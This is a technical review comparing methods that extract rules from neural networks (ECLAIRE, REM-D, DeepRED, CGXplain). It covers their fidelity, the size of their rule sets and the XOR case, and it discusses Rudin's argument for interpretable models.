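The two breast cancer tasks come from METABRIC, a collection of tumour data, and their features measure gene activity. On MB-HIST, 91.3% of tumours belong to one class, so a classifier that always predicted that class would be 91.3% accurate. Fidelities of around 89% on this task are therefore weak evidence for any method.

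### ECLAIRE against DeepRED and REM-D

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues divided each dataset into five parts, called folds, and used each fold once for testing and the other four for training. They ran each experiment on a 2016 laptop for at most six hours, and replaced C4.5 in DeepRED with the newer C5.0. The table shows the average number of rules, with the standard deviation across folds, and the average running time in seconds.

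| Dataset | DeepRED rules | REM-D rules | ECLAIRE rules | DeepRED time | REM-D time | ECLAIRE time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 9,150 ± 16,010 | 3,337 ± 6,281 | 87 ± 16 | 391 | 116 | 4 |
| MB-ER | 4,141 ± 8,023 | 1,573 ± 2,936 | 48 ± 15 | 329 | 155 | 61 |
| MB-HIST | 599 ± 355 | 71 ± 50 | 30 ± 12 | 523 | 129 | 54 |
| MAGIC | 5,143 ± 9,799 | 3,617 ± 6,748 | 396 ± 75 | 708 | 356 | 58 |
| MiniBooNE | 263 ± 298 | 1,183 ± 1,417 | 1,485 ± 132 | 3,983 | 2,981 | 2,931 |
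| Letters | 16,203 ± 11,208 | 13,144 ± 10,369 | 1,219 ± 71 | 2,849 | 1,577 | 473 |

ECLAIRE's rules were also more faithful than REM-D's on XOR (91.4% against 88.2%), MB-ER (94.7% against 92.3%), MAGIC (87.4% against 81.1%) and MiniBooNE (94.6% against 87.3%). The two methods tied on MB-HIST at 89.4%. ECLAIRE had the largest rule set only on MiniBooNE, where DeepRED and REM-D needed heavy pruning to finish. Their best results there came when C5.0 stopped splitting nodes with fewer than 2.5% or 3% of the training examples.

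On XOR, the standard deviations of the rule counts for DeepRED and REM-D are almost twice the averages. With five folds, that can happen only if a single fold produced most of the rules. For REM-D, about 16,000 rules in one fold and 200 in each of the others would give the published figures. A typical REM-D run may therefore have produced a few hundred rules, not the average of 3,337. ECLAIRE's main advantage on this task is that none of its runs produced a huge number of rules.

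Shams and colleagues, who developed REM-D, suspected that the random starting weights make some networks harder to interpret than others. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues doubt this, because ECLAIRE's rule sets varied much less than REM-D's. They attribute the difference to REM-D's multiplication of rules, which magnifies small changes in the trees. If slightly different training data led C5.0 to find six premises instead of four for each of three terms, REM-D would produce 216 rules instead of 64, while ECLAIRE would produce six instead of four. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues did not test this explanation separately, but the arithmetic makes it plausible.

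The fidelity figures are probably a little too high for every method, because Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tried several values for the smallest node that C5.0 may split and reported the rule set that did best on the test data. On the breast cancer tasks, they tried 14 values for ECLAIRE but only three for REM-D and DeepRED, so ECLAIRE's lead of two percentage points on MB-ER is weak evidence of higher fidelity. This way of choosing the setting is unlikely to explain the much larger differences in the number of rules.

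### Twenty-six letters

On the letters, DeepRED and REM-D matched the network's predictions on about 4% of inputs, no better than guessing among 26 classes. ECLAIRE matched 55.7%, slightly less than C5.0 trained directly on those predictions.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suspect that the second run of C5.0 is the cause. With 16,000 training examples, each letter has about 600. If five hidden-layer rules split the examples of one letter, each premise holds for about 120 of them. C5.0 then has to learn to predict whether a premise holds, and a tree that always answers "no" is already right more than 99% of the time.

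Adding the input features as one more "layer" raised fidelity to 64.7%. Replacing C5.0 with CART raised it to 85.3%, and making both changes raised it to 88.8%, but the rule sets grew to about 3,700 and 4,800 rules, with roughly 12 terms per rule. REM-D stayed at 11% even with CART. Much of ECLAIRE's failure on the letters therefore came from C5.0, but the more faithful rule sets are too large to read.

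Users can shrink ECLAIRE's rule sets with little loss of fidelity. On MiniBooNE, using half the training data roughly halved both the running time and the number of rules, and fidelity fell by no more than half a percentage point. Using only every third hidden layer had a similar effect. Dropping the quarter of the hidden-layer rules with the lowest confidence (the share of matching training examples that have the rule's class) also did little harm. Even so, halving the original 1,485 rules leaves more than 700. The results also depend strongly on the smallest node that C5.0 may split, which users must tune for each task.

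El Mekkaoui and colleagues find that research on rule extraction often neglects pruning the finished rules, although decompositional methods in particular can produce many redundant ones. For example, two rules describe the XOR task exactly, but ECLAIRE returned 87.

### Column generation

CGXplain replaces the tree learner with the one from *Boolean Decision Rules via Column Generation* (Dash, Günlük and Wei, 2018), which takes the size of the rule set into account from the start. This learner's rule sets contain rules for only one class, so no vote is needed. Numerical features first become yes/no conditions, such as "temperature > 38.0".

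In principle, the learner could list every possible premise and choose the best combination. Let $P$ be the examples that belong to the class and $Z$ the others. The variable $w_k$ is 1 if the learner selects rule $k$ and 0 if not, $K_i$ contains the rules whose premises example $i$ satisfies, and $\xi_i$ is 1 if the selected rules miss example $i$ in $P$. The task is

$$\min \; \sum_{i \in P} \xi_i + \sum_{i \in Z} \sum_{k \in K_i} w_k$$

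$$\text{subject to} \quad \xi_i + \sum_{k \in K_i} w_k \ge 1 \;\text{ for all } i \in P, \qquad \sum_k c_k w_k \le C$$

The optimisation minimises the Hamming loss. An example in the class adds 1 to the loss if no selected rule covers it, and an example outside the class adds 1 for every selected rule that covers it. The complexity $c_k$ of a rule is its number of terms plus one, and $C$ limits the total complexity of the selected rules.

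Twenty yes/no conditions already allow more than a million premises, so the full problem is far too large for most real data. Column generation avoids writing it out by alternating between two smaller problems:

- The master linear program contains only the candidate rules found so far. It may select fractions of rules, which makes it fast to solve. Its solution also gives each example in $P$ a weight $\mu_i$ between 0 and 1, which measures how much the loss would fall if another rule covered that example.
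- The pricing problem uses these weights to search for a new rule that would improve the solution.

With separate penalties $\lambda_0$ for each rule and $\lambda_1$ for each term, as in CGXplain, the pricing problem looks for the rule with the lowest value of

$$\sum_{i \in Z} \delta_i - \sum_{i \in P} \mu_i \delta_i + \lambda_0 + \lambda_1 t$$

where $\delta_i$ is 1 if example $i$ satisfies the premise and $t$ is the number of terms. If the value is negative, the rule's benefit exceeds its cost, and the rule joins the master program as a new column in its table of coefficients. The two problems alternate until no such rule exists or time runs out. The learner then solves the original selection problem, with whole rules only, for the candidates it has generated.

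If no improving rule remains and the last master program selects only whole rules, the rule set is provably the best for the training data. Otherwise, the value of the fully solved master program still limits how much better any other rule set could be. *Interpretable and Fair Boolean Rule Sets via Column Generation* (2021), a later paper on the method, notes that a more exhaustive search could always find the best set but would take too long in practice. Dash and colleagues think it is feasible to find a provably best set for up to a couple of thousand examples and a few hundred yes/no conditions. For larger datasets, they set time limits and add a quick search for premises with up to five terms. For the largest, they also run the pricing problem on random samples of examples and conditions.

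In a comparison with three other recent rule learners on 15 datasets, the method offered the best trade-off between accuracy and simplicity on seven. None of the others did so on more than two.

### Choosing between two rule sets

Suppose the network classifies 40 of 100 patients as "infection", and the learner has to choose between two rule sets for that class. Set A contains one rule, "temperature > 38.5". Set B contains two, "temperature > 39.0" and "heart rate > 100 AND temperature > 38.0".

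| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients missed | 4 | 1 |
| Patients wrongly covered | 3 | 2, one of them by both rules |
| Hamming loss | 4 + 3 = 7 | 1 + 3 = 4 |
| Rules and terms | 1 and 1 | 2 and 3 |
| Total cost with both penalties at 0.5 | 7 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 8 | 4 + 1 + 1.5 = 6.5 |
| Total cost with both penalties at 2 | 7 + 2 + 2 = 11 | 4 + 4 + 6 = 14 |

The learner selects B, which makes fewer errors, when penalties are low, and A, which is shorter, when they are high. A limit on complexity can also make it select A. In the measure used by Dash and colleagues, A has a complexity of 2 and B has a complexity of 5, so a limit of 4 rules out B.

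The pricing problem decides whether the learner ever considers B. Say the master program so far contains only "temperature > 39.0", which misses nine patients and wrongly covers one. The second rule of B would cover eight of the nine missed patients, but also two patients outside the class. To keep the example simple, give each missed patient a weight of 1 and everyone else a weight of 0. With both penalties at 0.5, the value of the new rule is

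$$2 - 8 + 0.5 + 2 \times 0.5 = -4.5$$

so the learner adds it. With both penalties at 2, the value is 2 − 8 + 2 + 4 = 0, and the rule stays out because it would bring no improvement.

### Using hidden layers to repair the rules

CGXplain has two versions. CGX-ped, the pedagogical version, applies column generation to the network's outputs. CGX-dec starts from CGX-ped's rules and searches the hidden layers for ways to correct them.

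Suppose CGX-ped returned only "temperature > 39.0", which disagrees with the network on ten of the 100 patients. CGX-dec then proceeds as follows:

1. It labels each patient by whether the rule set and the network disagree.
2. It uses column generation to predict these disagreements from the activations of a hidden layer. One resulting rule might have the premise "$q > 0.6$".
3. It combines yes/no conditions on the input features and picks the combination that best matches this premise, say "heart rate > 100 AND temperature > 38.0". Hemker and colleagues call this step direct substitution.
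4. It adds the new rule on trial. There are now three disagreements instead of ten, so fidelity rises from 90% to 97% and the rule stays. If fidelity had not risen, CGX-dec would have discarded it.

It repeats this for the other hidden rules and layers. If nothing from the hidden layers helps, the result is the same as for CGX-ped, as happened on XOR.

When all rules predict "infection", the repair can correct missed infections by adding a rule, but it cannot remove false alarms. The trial in the last step also uses the training data, so a rule can be kept because it corrects one training example, even if it has no value for new patients.

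Direct substitution can also require a lot of computation. With 1,000 features and nine thresholds for each, there are 18,000 "above" or "at most" conditions and about 162 million pairs of them. Hemker and colleagues say the main limitation of CGX-dec is its running time, which depends heavily on the number of features and grows with the number of hidden layers.

### How short the rule sets become

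The table compares the two versions with ECLAIRE. The numbers in brackets are terms.

| Dataset | ECLAIRE fidelity | CGX-dec fidelity | ECLAIRE rules | CGX-ped rules | CGX-dec rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 91.4% | 92.4% | 87 (263) | 3.6 (10.4) | 3.6 (10.4) |
| MAGIC | 87.4% | 91.5% | 392 (1,513) | 5.0 (11.6) | 7.4 (11.6) |
| MB-ER | 94.7% | 94.7% | 48 (138) | 4.2 (17.0) | 5.9 (21.8) |
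| MB-HIST | 89.4% | 89.6% | 30 (75) | 5.2 (27.8) | 6.8 (32.2) |
| FICO | unclear | 92.4% | 161 (298) | 3.6 (9.6) | 5.1 (13.4) |

CGX-dec never averaged more than eight rules, and it was at least as faithful as ECLAIRE on the four datasets with usable figures. ECLAIRE's published fidelity and accuracy on FICO (66.5% and 84.9%) look swapped, because the network's accuracy was only a little over 70% and most other methods had similar accuracy.

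On MAGIC, ECLAIRE needed about 50 times as many rules as CGX-dec. Hemker and colleagues report a factor of over 100, which fits the term counts instead. The term count for CGX-dec is also doubtful, because it is identical to the one published for CGX-ped, down to the standard deviation, although CGX-dec has more rules. The paper also reports that CGX-dec uses over 80% fewer terms than ECLAIRE. This holds for four of the five datasets, but on MB-HIST the reduction is only 57%, because CGX-dec's rules there are fewer but longer, with almost five terms each compared with about 2.5 for ECLAIRE.

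The fidelity comparison is less reliable than the size comparison. ECLAIRE's figures are nearly identical to those published in 2021, so Hemker and colleagues probably took them from the earlier publication. They trained their own networks with newly tuned settings, so the two methods were probably applied to different networks. That could easily explain a difference of one or two percentage points in fidelity, but it is unlikely to explain a fifty-fold difference in the number of rules.

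Part of the reduction comes from CGXplain producing rules for only one class and using the other as the default, while ECLAIRE produces rules for every class. But most of it seems to come from column generation itself, which also produced about five rules when trained on the true labels of the MAGIC data, without any network. Other learners that don't use hidden layers did not always produce such small rule sets. RIPPER, a rule learner from 1995 that adds one rule at a time, was slightly more faithful on MAGIC than CGX-dec (91.9%) when trained on the network's answers, but it needed 152 rules. Bayesian Rule Sets, which control size through prior probabilities, matched the XOR network on 91.3% of inputs with nine rules, but those rules contained 81 terms.

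### Does the same network give the same rules?

Two different rule sets for the same network can confuse users, even if both are faithful. Hemker and colleagues therefore repeated the extraction with different random seeds, keeping the data and the network fixed. Each version of CGXplain returned the same rule set every time, whereas ECLAIRE's rules changed. The researchers attribute CGXplain's consistency to its solver, whose result does not depend on its starting point.

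The guarantee would not automatically extend to the version of column generation for very large datasets, because that version draws random samples. It also does not cover retraining. Across different data splits and newly trained networks, CGXplain produced an average of 3.6 rules on XOR, with a standard deviation of 1.8. ECLAIRE produced an average of 87, with a standard deviation of 16, which is less variation relative to the average. A hospital that retrains its network on new patients should expect the rules to change with either method.

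### Later methods

Several methods since 2021 simplify the hidden layers before extracting rules. DeXIRE (2022), which Hemker and colleagues class as decompositional, copies the network, restricts every hidden activation in the copy to −1 or 1, and trains it a little further. It then finds units that usually take the same value for a given class, turns these patterns into logical rules, and drops rules that cover too few examples. On small datasets it was often about as faithful as ECLAIRE, with somewhat shorter rules. But its fidelity depended heavily on the threshold for dropping rules. On handwritten digits, fidelity was 43% at the default threshold and 79% at a lower one, close to ECLAIRE's 81%.

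Another approach keeps ECLAIRE and simplifies the network's inputs. In *Integration of local and global features explanation with global rules extraction*, Contreras, Schumacher and Calvaresi (2022) ranked the 30 features of a breast cancer dataset by importance, removed the least important ones, retrained the network and then ran ECLAIRE. Fidelity was 91% with all 30 features and between 92% and 98% with fewer, depending on how they ranked the features. The shortest rule set had a single threshold, on how indented the cell outlines were, and agreed with the network on 92% of cases. As with other methods that involve retraining, the rules describe the retrained network rather than the original.

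A short rule set can match the network poorly. In one run by Contreras and colleagues, ECLAIRE extracted only the rule that a tumour is benign if the average radius of its cells is above 12.76, and malignant otherwise. This rule, taken from a first version of the full network, agreed with the network on 42% of cases. Swapping its two answers would have raised that to 58%. After Contreras and colleagues changed the structure of the model, ECLAIRE returned the rules with 91% fidelity.

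Substitution is also optional. *xDNN(ASP)* (Trieu and Son, 2026) extracts rules for each layer with C5.0, much as REM-D does, but stores them as a logic program without merging them. A solver then works out the answer for a given input. For the earlier rule with three terms, four premises per term and three terms per premise, the program stores one rule for the class, 12 for its three terms and 144 for the 36 terms in those 12 rules, or 157 in all. REM-D would have to write out 16,777,216 rules.

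Six stored rules are enough for an XOR network with two inputs that are each 0 or 1. The answer is 0 if a certain unit in the second layer is at most −0.37, and 1 otherwise. That unit is at most −0.37 when a unit in the first layer is either at most 0.22, because both inputs are 0, or above 0.75, because both are 1. Readers can also see from the chain of rules which hidden units matter. After finding that only a few of the 128 units in one network had much influence, Trieu and Son trained a network with ten units that was just as accurate.

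In larger networks, following such chains takes more effort than reading a rule about the inputs. Trieu and Son report that the program grows in proportion to the network, and concede that the program may be hard to inspect by eye. The growth is proportional only if the rules use a limited number of different thresholds for each unit.

On the ten-feature XOR task, Trieu and Son's programs were right on 92.6% to 94% of test inputs, and the networks on 95.1% to 96.3%. On a harder version with three relevant features, the programs reached 81% to 83%, compared with over 90% for the networks. Trieu and Son define fidelity by comparing the two accuracies, which does not measure how often the program and the network give the same answer.

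They also ran ECLAIRE on one of their XOR networks. Its accuracy was 99.5% in one fold and about 65% in another, a much wider spread than in 2021. A likely reason is that this network had a single hidden layer, compared with three in the 2021 test, so ECLAIRE had no rules from other layers to outvote a bad set.

Researchers disagree about how far these methods can scale. *NEUROLOGIC* (2025), which presents a competing method, objects that DeepRED, ECLAIRE and CGXplain typically work only for very small networks because the search grows exponentially with the number of features. That reason does not hold for ECLAIRE with C5.0, whose proven bound on running time grows only linearly with the width of the layers. It applies better to column generation, where the number of possible premises does grow exponentially. The networks in these experiments were small, however. The largest, for MiniBooNE,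 had five hidden layers with 248 units in total, and El Mekkaoui and colleagues found that most extraction methods were designed for networks with at most three hidden layers.

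## What the network and its hidden layers add to the rules

A rule learner can be trained on the true labels, on the network's predictions, or on those predictions together with the hidden layers. Espinosa Zarlenga et al. and Hemker et al. compared all three. Adding the hidden layers usually raised fidelity by no more than two percentage points. The much larger gain on the artificial XOR task was due to the rule learner.

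### Why a greedy tree fails on XOR

In the XOR task, only the first two of the ten features matter. When Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained C5.0 on the network's predictions, it found no rules and always predicted the same class, which matched the network on 53% of test inputs. ECLAIRE, which also runs C5.0 on the hidden activations, matched the network on 91.4%.

C5.0 is greedy, so it picks the best cut at each step and never revises it. No first cut, including one at $x_1 = 0.5$, is useful on its own, because half of the inputs belong to class 1 at any value of any single feature. In a finite sample, some cut always looks slightly better by chance, and it is usually on one of the eight irrelevant features. *Breiman meets Bellman* (2023) proves for a similar dataset that the first greedy cut is random.

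When the label is the XOR of two features, each feature becomes useful to a tree only after a cut on the other. *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators* (Tan, Klusowski and Balasubramanian, 2024) calls this a "marginal signal bottleneck". It proves that, with yes/no features, greedy trees need a number of examples that grows exponentially with the number of features, while the tree that fits the data best needs a number that grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. The bottleneck remains even if the labels contain no errors, so replacing true labels with a network's answers cannot remove it. Networks can avoid it. The paper cites a proof that a two-layer network can learn XOR from a number of examples roughly proportional to the number of features.

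Hidden layers help C5.0 because they can break XOR into easier problems. Suppose one hidden unit is strongly active only when $x_1$ is above 0.5 and $x_2$ is not, which is true of a quarter of all inputs. A cut on its activation gives C5.0 a useful start, because it leaves only class 1 on one side and 33% class 1 on the other. ECLAIRE then has to express the premise that this unit is strongly active in terms of the input features. A first cut on $x_1$ helps here too, because the premise holds for half of the inputs with $x_1$ above 0.5 and for none of the others.

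### Solving XOR without hidden layers

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues considered XOR hard for pedagogical methods in general. They had predicted that hidden layers would help by acting as "implicit data augmentation". Hemker and colleagues later tried more rule learners on the same task. The ± values in all tables below are standard deviations across five folds.

| Rule learner | Learns from | Fidelity on XOR | Rules |
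|---|---|---|---|
| C5.0 | Network's answers | 53.0 ± 0.2% | 1 |
| RIPPER | Network's answers | 53.5 ± 3.9% | 7.4 |
| Bayesian Rule Sets | Network's answers | 91.3 ± 2.0% | 9.0 |
| Column generation (CGX-ped) | Network's answers | 92.4 ± 1.1% | 3.6 |
| ECLAIRE | Answers and hidden layers | 91.4 ± 2.4% | 87 |
| CGX-dec | Answers and hidden layers | 92.4 ± 1.1% | 3.6 |
| Column generation | True labels | 78.0 ± 16.8% | 5.2 |

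CGX-ped doesn't use the network's hidden layers, yet it matched the network slightly more often than ECLAIRE. C5.0 and RIPPER, the two pedagogical learners that failed, build their rules greedily, one condition at a time. The two that succeeded can evaluate a whole premise at once, such as "$x_1 > 0.5$ AND $x_2 \le 0.5$", which covers only class 1. The failure therefore comes from greedy learning rather than pedagogical extraction.

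Tree learners can also avoid the problem by looking ahead. *A Moving-Horizon Approximate Branch-and-Reduce Method for Deep Classification Trees* (2026) shows that on XOR-style data a greedy tree splits first on an irrelevant feature, while a search two levels deep can find the right pair. *Near Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (2025) proves that on some data a tree with lookahead comes close to perfect accuracy, while a greedy tree of the same depth stays near 50%. Either learner could be trained on a network's predictions instead of true labels.

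Neither the ECLAIRE paper nor the CGXplain paper tests a method that submits new inputs to the network, as TREPAN does. Such a test would show whether hidden layers offer more than actual data augmentation. The result is hard to predict because TREPAN would not run out of examples, but it chooses its first condition greedily. *Pando* (2026), which compares ways of recovering tree-like rules from a model, suggests that information from inside the model helps most when examples are scarce. With only three examples, a method that used the model's gradients was about ten percentage points more accurate than one that used the examples alone, and the gap narrowed with more examples.

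A couple of failed runs may explain why, in the last row of the table, column generation appears to learn XOR better from the network than from the true labels. The rules learned from labels averaged 81.1% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 18.5 points. Three folds near 95% and two near 60% would give about these figures. The network's answers cannot have helped by being cleaner, because the true labels contain no errors here.

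CGX-ped's rules were right on 96.7% of inputs but agreed with the network on only 92.4%. With two classes, exactly one of the two models is right whenever they disagree. They disagreed on 7.6% of inputs and the rules were wrong on only 3.3%, so the network was wrong and the rules were right on at least 4.3%. A reader could learn the XOR rule from this surrogate, but little about where the network makes mistakes.

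### Fidelity on five datasets

The next table shows column generation with each of the three sources, so only the information available to the learner changes.

| Dataset | True labels | Network's answers (CGX-ped) | Hidden layers as well (CGX-dec) | Gain from hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 78.0 ± 16.8% | 92.4 ± 1.1% | 92.4 ± 1.1% | 0 |
| MB-HIST | 88.5 ± 2.3% | 89.1 ± 3.6% | 89.6 ± 3.6% | 0.5 |
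| MB-ER | 92.1 ± 1.1% | 93.7 ± 1.1% | 94.7 ± 0.9% | 1.0 |
| MAGIC | 85.7 ± 2.5% | 90.4 ± 1.7% | 91.5 ± 1.3% | 1.1 |
| FICO | 86.4 ± 2.8% | 91.1 ± 0.1% | 92.4 ± 0.2% | 1.3 |

Rules trained without the network agreed with it on 78% to 92% of inputs, because both had learned the same task. Training the rules on the network's outputs raised agreement by less than two percentage points on the two breast cancer datasets, MB-HIST and MB-ER, and by almost five on MAGIC and FICO.

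Hidden layers added between 0 and 1.3 points. The gain is clearly larger than the variation between folds only on FICO. Differences within each fold would be a fairer test, since CGX-dec starts from CGX-ped's rules, but the averages do not show them. ECLAIRE beat C5.0 trained on the network's answers by similar margins of 0.1 points on MB-HIST, 0.5 on MiniBooNE, 1.7 on MB-ER and 2.0 on MAGIC, but was 4.6 points behind on the letters. ECLAIRE also needed many more rules, for example 396 instead of 58 on MAGIC.

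Hemker and colleagues conclude that hidden layers help more on harder tasks, where the network makes more errors. The two extremes fit this claim. There was no gain on XOR, which networks learn well, and the largest gain was on FICO, where the network's accuracy was just over 70%. The datasets in between fit less well. In the 2021 experiments, network accuracy was 97.9% on MB-ER and 91.2% on MB-HIST, yet the gain was twice as large on MB-ER, the easier task. The gain was also slightly larger on MB-ER (16%) than on FICO (15%) as a share of the disagreements that CGX-ped left. Overall, the results on these five datasets hardly support the claimed trend.

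The network's error rate may also be the wrong measure of how hard it is to reproduce the network's answers with rules, because it reflects how hard the true classes are to predict. A network can follow a simple pattern and still often be wrong. The FICO network was wrong on almost 30% of applicants, but about five rules reproduced 92% of its answers.

### Rudin's case for interpretable models

If rules learned from true labels are nearly as good as rules learned from the network, a surrogate may be unnecessary. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that developers should build an interpretable model from the start when a decision can seriously affect someone's life.

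She first argues that interpretable models are usually almost as accurate as complex ones when the data consist of meaningful features, such as age or blood pressure. In her work on New York's power grid, algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, and larger improvements came from interpreting the results and correcting the data. She also cites COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors, but three rules about age, sex and earlier offences were about as accurate on data from Florida. COMPAS shows that complexity can be pointless, but it is weak evidence about networks because experts designed it by hand.

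Rudin uses the Rashomon set, which contains all models whose accuracy is close to the best, to explain why accurate and interpretable models should often exist. Limited data often allow many such models, and a large and varied set probably includes a simple one. The FICO results illustrate how different similarly accurate models can be. Rules learned from the true labels were right on 70.6% of applicants, about as many as the network, but the two gave different answers for almost 14%. Rudin's argument makes a simple model likely but doesn't guarantee one, and Rudin concedes that it may be hard to find. For example, two rules together describe XOR perfectly, but C5.0 finds neither.

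Her next objection is that "explanations must be wrong". A surrogate that matched the network everywhere could replace it, and one that matches it on 90% of inputs is wrong about the other 10%. She concludes that users cannot trust the explanations or the network. Her conclusion is too strong for rule-based surrogates, because a program can run both models on every patient and withhold the explanation whenever their answers differ.

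That check does not help when the two models agree for different reasons, which is a more serious problem. Suppose a model predicts arrests from age and criminal history, both of which are correlated with race. A surrogate might reproduce its predictions with a rule about race, even though the model never uses race. According to Rudin, the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it approximated COMPAS with a linear model that included race and concluded that COMPAS was biased. The Rashomon argument makes the problem worse, because if many different models predict the true classes about equally well, many different rule sets may also predict the network's answers about equally well.

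Finally, a surrogate leaves developers with two models to check for errors instead of one. This is a good reason not to build a network that needs a surrogate. It is less helpful to an auditor examining a network that a company already uses, because the auditor would learn nothing about that network from a new interpretable model.

Rudin accepts that interpretable models can require more computation, expertise and work. She also accepts that some applications may need a black box, although she had not yet encountered a high-stakes application that did.

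### Testing the argument on the same data

The accuracy figures offer a partial test of Rudin's first claim. The network accuracies come from the 2021 experiments, except for FICO.

| Dataset | Column generation, true labels | CGX-dec | C5.0, true labels | ECLAIRE | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 81.1 ± 18.5% | 96.7 ± 1.7% | 52.6% | 91.8 ± 2.6% | 96.6 ± 1.9% |
| MB-HIST | 91.1 ± 1.4% | 90.2 ± 2.5% | 89.7 ± 2.0% | 88.9 ± 2.3% | 91.2 ± 3.5% |
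| MB-ER | 92.0 ± 1.1% | 92.4 ± 0.7% | 91.1 ± 1.9% | 94.1 ± 1.6% | 97.9 ± 0.3% |
| MAGIC | 82.7 ± 0.3% | 84.4 ± 0.8% | 81.6 ± 4.6% | 84.6 ± 0.5% | 86.3 ± 1.8% |
| FICO | 70.6 ± 0.4% | 71.4 ± 1.0% | not tested | unclear | just over 70% |
| MiniBooNE | not tested | not tested | 91.7 ± 0.2% | 91.4 ± 0.3% | unclear |
| Letters | not tested | not tested | 63.1 ± 2.5% | 55.7 ± 4.4% | 95.0 ± 0.2% |

The MiniBooNE network's published accuracy of 97.9% cannot be right. ECLAIRE's rules were correct on 91.4% of cases and agreed with the network on 94.6%, so the network was correct on at most 96.8%.

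Rudin's claim holds on FICO, where three or four rules learned from the true labels were about as accurate as the network. It also holds on MB-HIST, though always predicting the more common class does just as well there. The network was more accurate than rules that column generation learned from the labels, by 3.6 points on MAGIC and 5.9 points on MB-ER. On the letters, even 909 rules from the tree learner CART were nine points less accurate than the network. However, these comparisons cover only rules, and Rudin also recommends other interpretable models. An additive model that she helped build won a prize in the FICO challenge.

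The surrogates recovered part of the network's advantage. On MB-ER and MAGIC, ECLAIRE's rules were three points more accurate than those C5.0 learned from the true labels, but ECLAIRE produced far more rules (48 against 18 on MB-ER and 396 against 33 on MAGIC). On the same two datasets, CGX-dec was 0.4 and 1.7 points more accurate than column generation trained on the labels. On MB-HIST, both surrogates were slightly less accurate than the rules learned from labels.

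Relabelling the data was not enough to produce these gains. On datasets other than XOR, replacing the true labels with the network's predictions changed the accuracy of C5.0 and column generation by between −2.3 and +1.6 points. In experiments from the 1990s, TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's, but TREPAN also used the network to label thousands of new inputs. If accuracy is the only goal, it therefore makes sense to try the true labels first, because a network that only relabels the same examples will probably add little.

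### Recent evidence on tabular data

Networks have improved considerably on tabular data since Rudin's article. *TabArena* (2025) ranks models by Elo rating, which depends on how often each model beats the others across datasets. In its 2025 results, two tuned networks led with 1,569 and 1,552 points, and the best boosted trees (large collections of trees that correct each other's errors) had 1,532. Pretrained networks, which predict from a new table's labelled examples without retraining, have since moved ahead. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents a network that has 1,676 points and ranks only 11th of 99, on a scale that gives a default random forest 1,000. Elo ratings don't measure the size of each win, so a network may beat a simple model on most datasets and still be only slightly more accurate.

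Other evidence suggests that interpretable models are often only slightly less accurate than opaque ones. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) cites a study of 16 biopharmaceutical tasks in which opaque ensembles were only slightly more accurate than trees and rule lists. *XNNTab* (2025) presents an interpretable network that beat the usual interpretable models on almost all datasets tested. On one of them, it performed about as well as an ordinary network but slightly worse than boosted trees and a random forest.

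*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared interpretable models with each other on 216 datasets. On the 79 classification datasets, additive models called explainable boosting machines had a slight lead, but most methods' results overlapped and no ranking was stable, so someone following Rudin's advice has to try several kinds of model. Methods that search for especially small models took much longer to train.

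Additive models score each feature separately and add up the scores. According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), they remain competitive with networks on tabular data, particularly small datasets, but do worse when combinations of many features matter. XOR shows the limitation with only two features. An additive model would need scores $f_1$ and $f_2$ for which

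$$f_1(0) + f_2(0) \quad \text{and} \quad f_1(1) + f_2(1)$$

are both below the threshold for class 1, while

$$f_1(0) + f_2(1) \quad \text{and} \quad f_1(1) + f_2(0)$$

are both above it. That is impossible because the two pairs have the same total. Two rules solve the problem exactly, so the right kind of interpretable model can matter more than the choice between an interpretable model and a network.

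Vidal and Ferry report that optimal trees are often a few percentage points more accurate than greedy ones, but that single trees of either kind are rarely competitive on complex tasks. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends starting with simple models and measuring what each increase in complexity gains. Rudin proposes a policy requiring organisations that introduce a black box to publicly report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The evidence supports this proposal more than it supports a general rule for or against networks.

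### Do the rules show how the network computes?

Hemker and colleagues write that decompositional methods can come closer to representing how a network makes a prediction. The finished rules alone cannot show this, because they contain only input features. If two networks produce the same output for every input, the same rules describe both equally well, even if their hidden layers work differently. The hidden activations only help to find the rules. CGX-dec then keeps a rule if it raises fidelity, which depends only on inputs and outputs.

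Intermediate rules, such as "IF $p > 0.7$ AND $q \le 0.4$ THEN infection", mention hidden units. But C5.0 chooses $p$ and $q$ because they predict the network's answer, even if the answer doesn't depend on them. A unit whose outgoing weights are all zero could appear in such a rule. To find out whether a unit matters, a researcher would have to change its activation and see whether the answer changes. DeepRED's intermediate rules did match the real steps of the parity network, but DeepRED's developers had built that network by hand and already knew the steps.

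Using hidden layers does not ensure that the rules rely on the right input features. On XOR, ECLAIRE's rules rarely used the eight irrelevant features, but many of REM-D's and DeepRED's rules did. Hemker and colleagues ranked the features by their importance in the rules and compared these rankings with those from SHAP and LIME, two methods for explaining a network's individual predictions. CGX-dec's ranking was closer to theirs than ECLAIRE's on every dataset. But CGX-dec and ECLAIRE are both decompositional methods, so the comparison cannot show whether using hidden layers brought the rankings closer.

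## What fidelity measures and what it misses

Fidelity, the usual score for a surrogate, limits how far the surrogate's accuracy can differ from the network's. But it is an average over ordinary inputs and compares only outputs, so it can be high even if the rules fail on a small group of patients or rely on different features than the network does.

### How far accuracy can differ

Let $a$ be the share of inputs on which only the rules give the true class, and $b$ the share on which only the network does. The difference in accuracy is $a - b$, and the rules and the network disagree on every input counted in $a$ or $b$. This gives the bound mentioned earlier:

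$$|\text{accuracy}(g) - \text{accuracy}(f)| = |a - b| \le a + b \le 1 - \text{fidelity}(g)$$

*How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) uses a more general version of this bound. For any three classifiers A, B and C, the number of inputs on which A and C disagree is at most the number on which A and B disagree plus the number on which B and C disagree. The bound above is the case where the true labels take the place of C.

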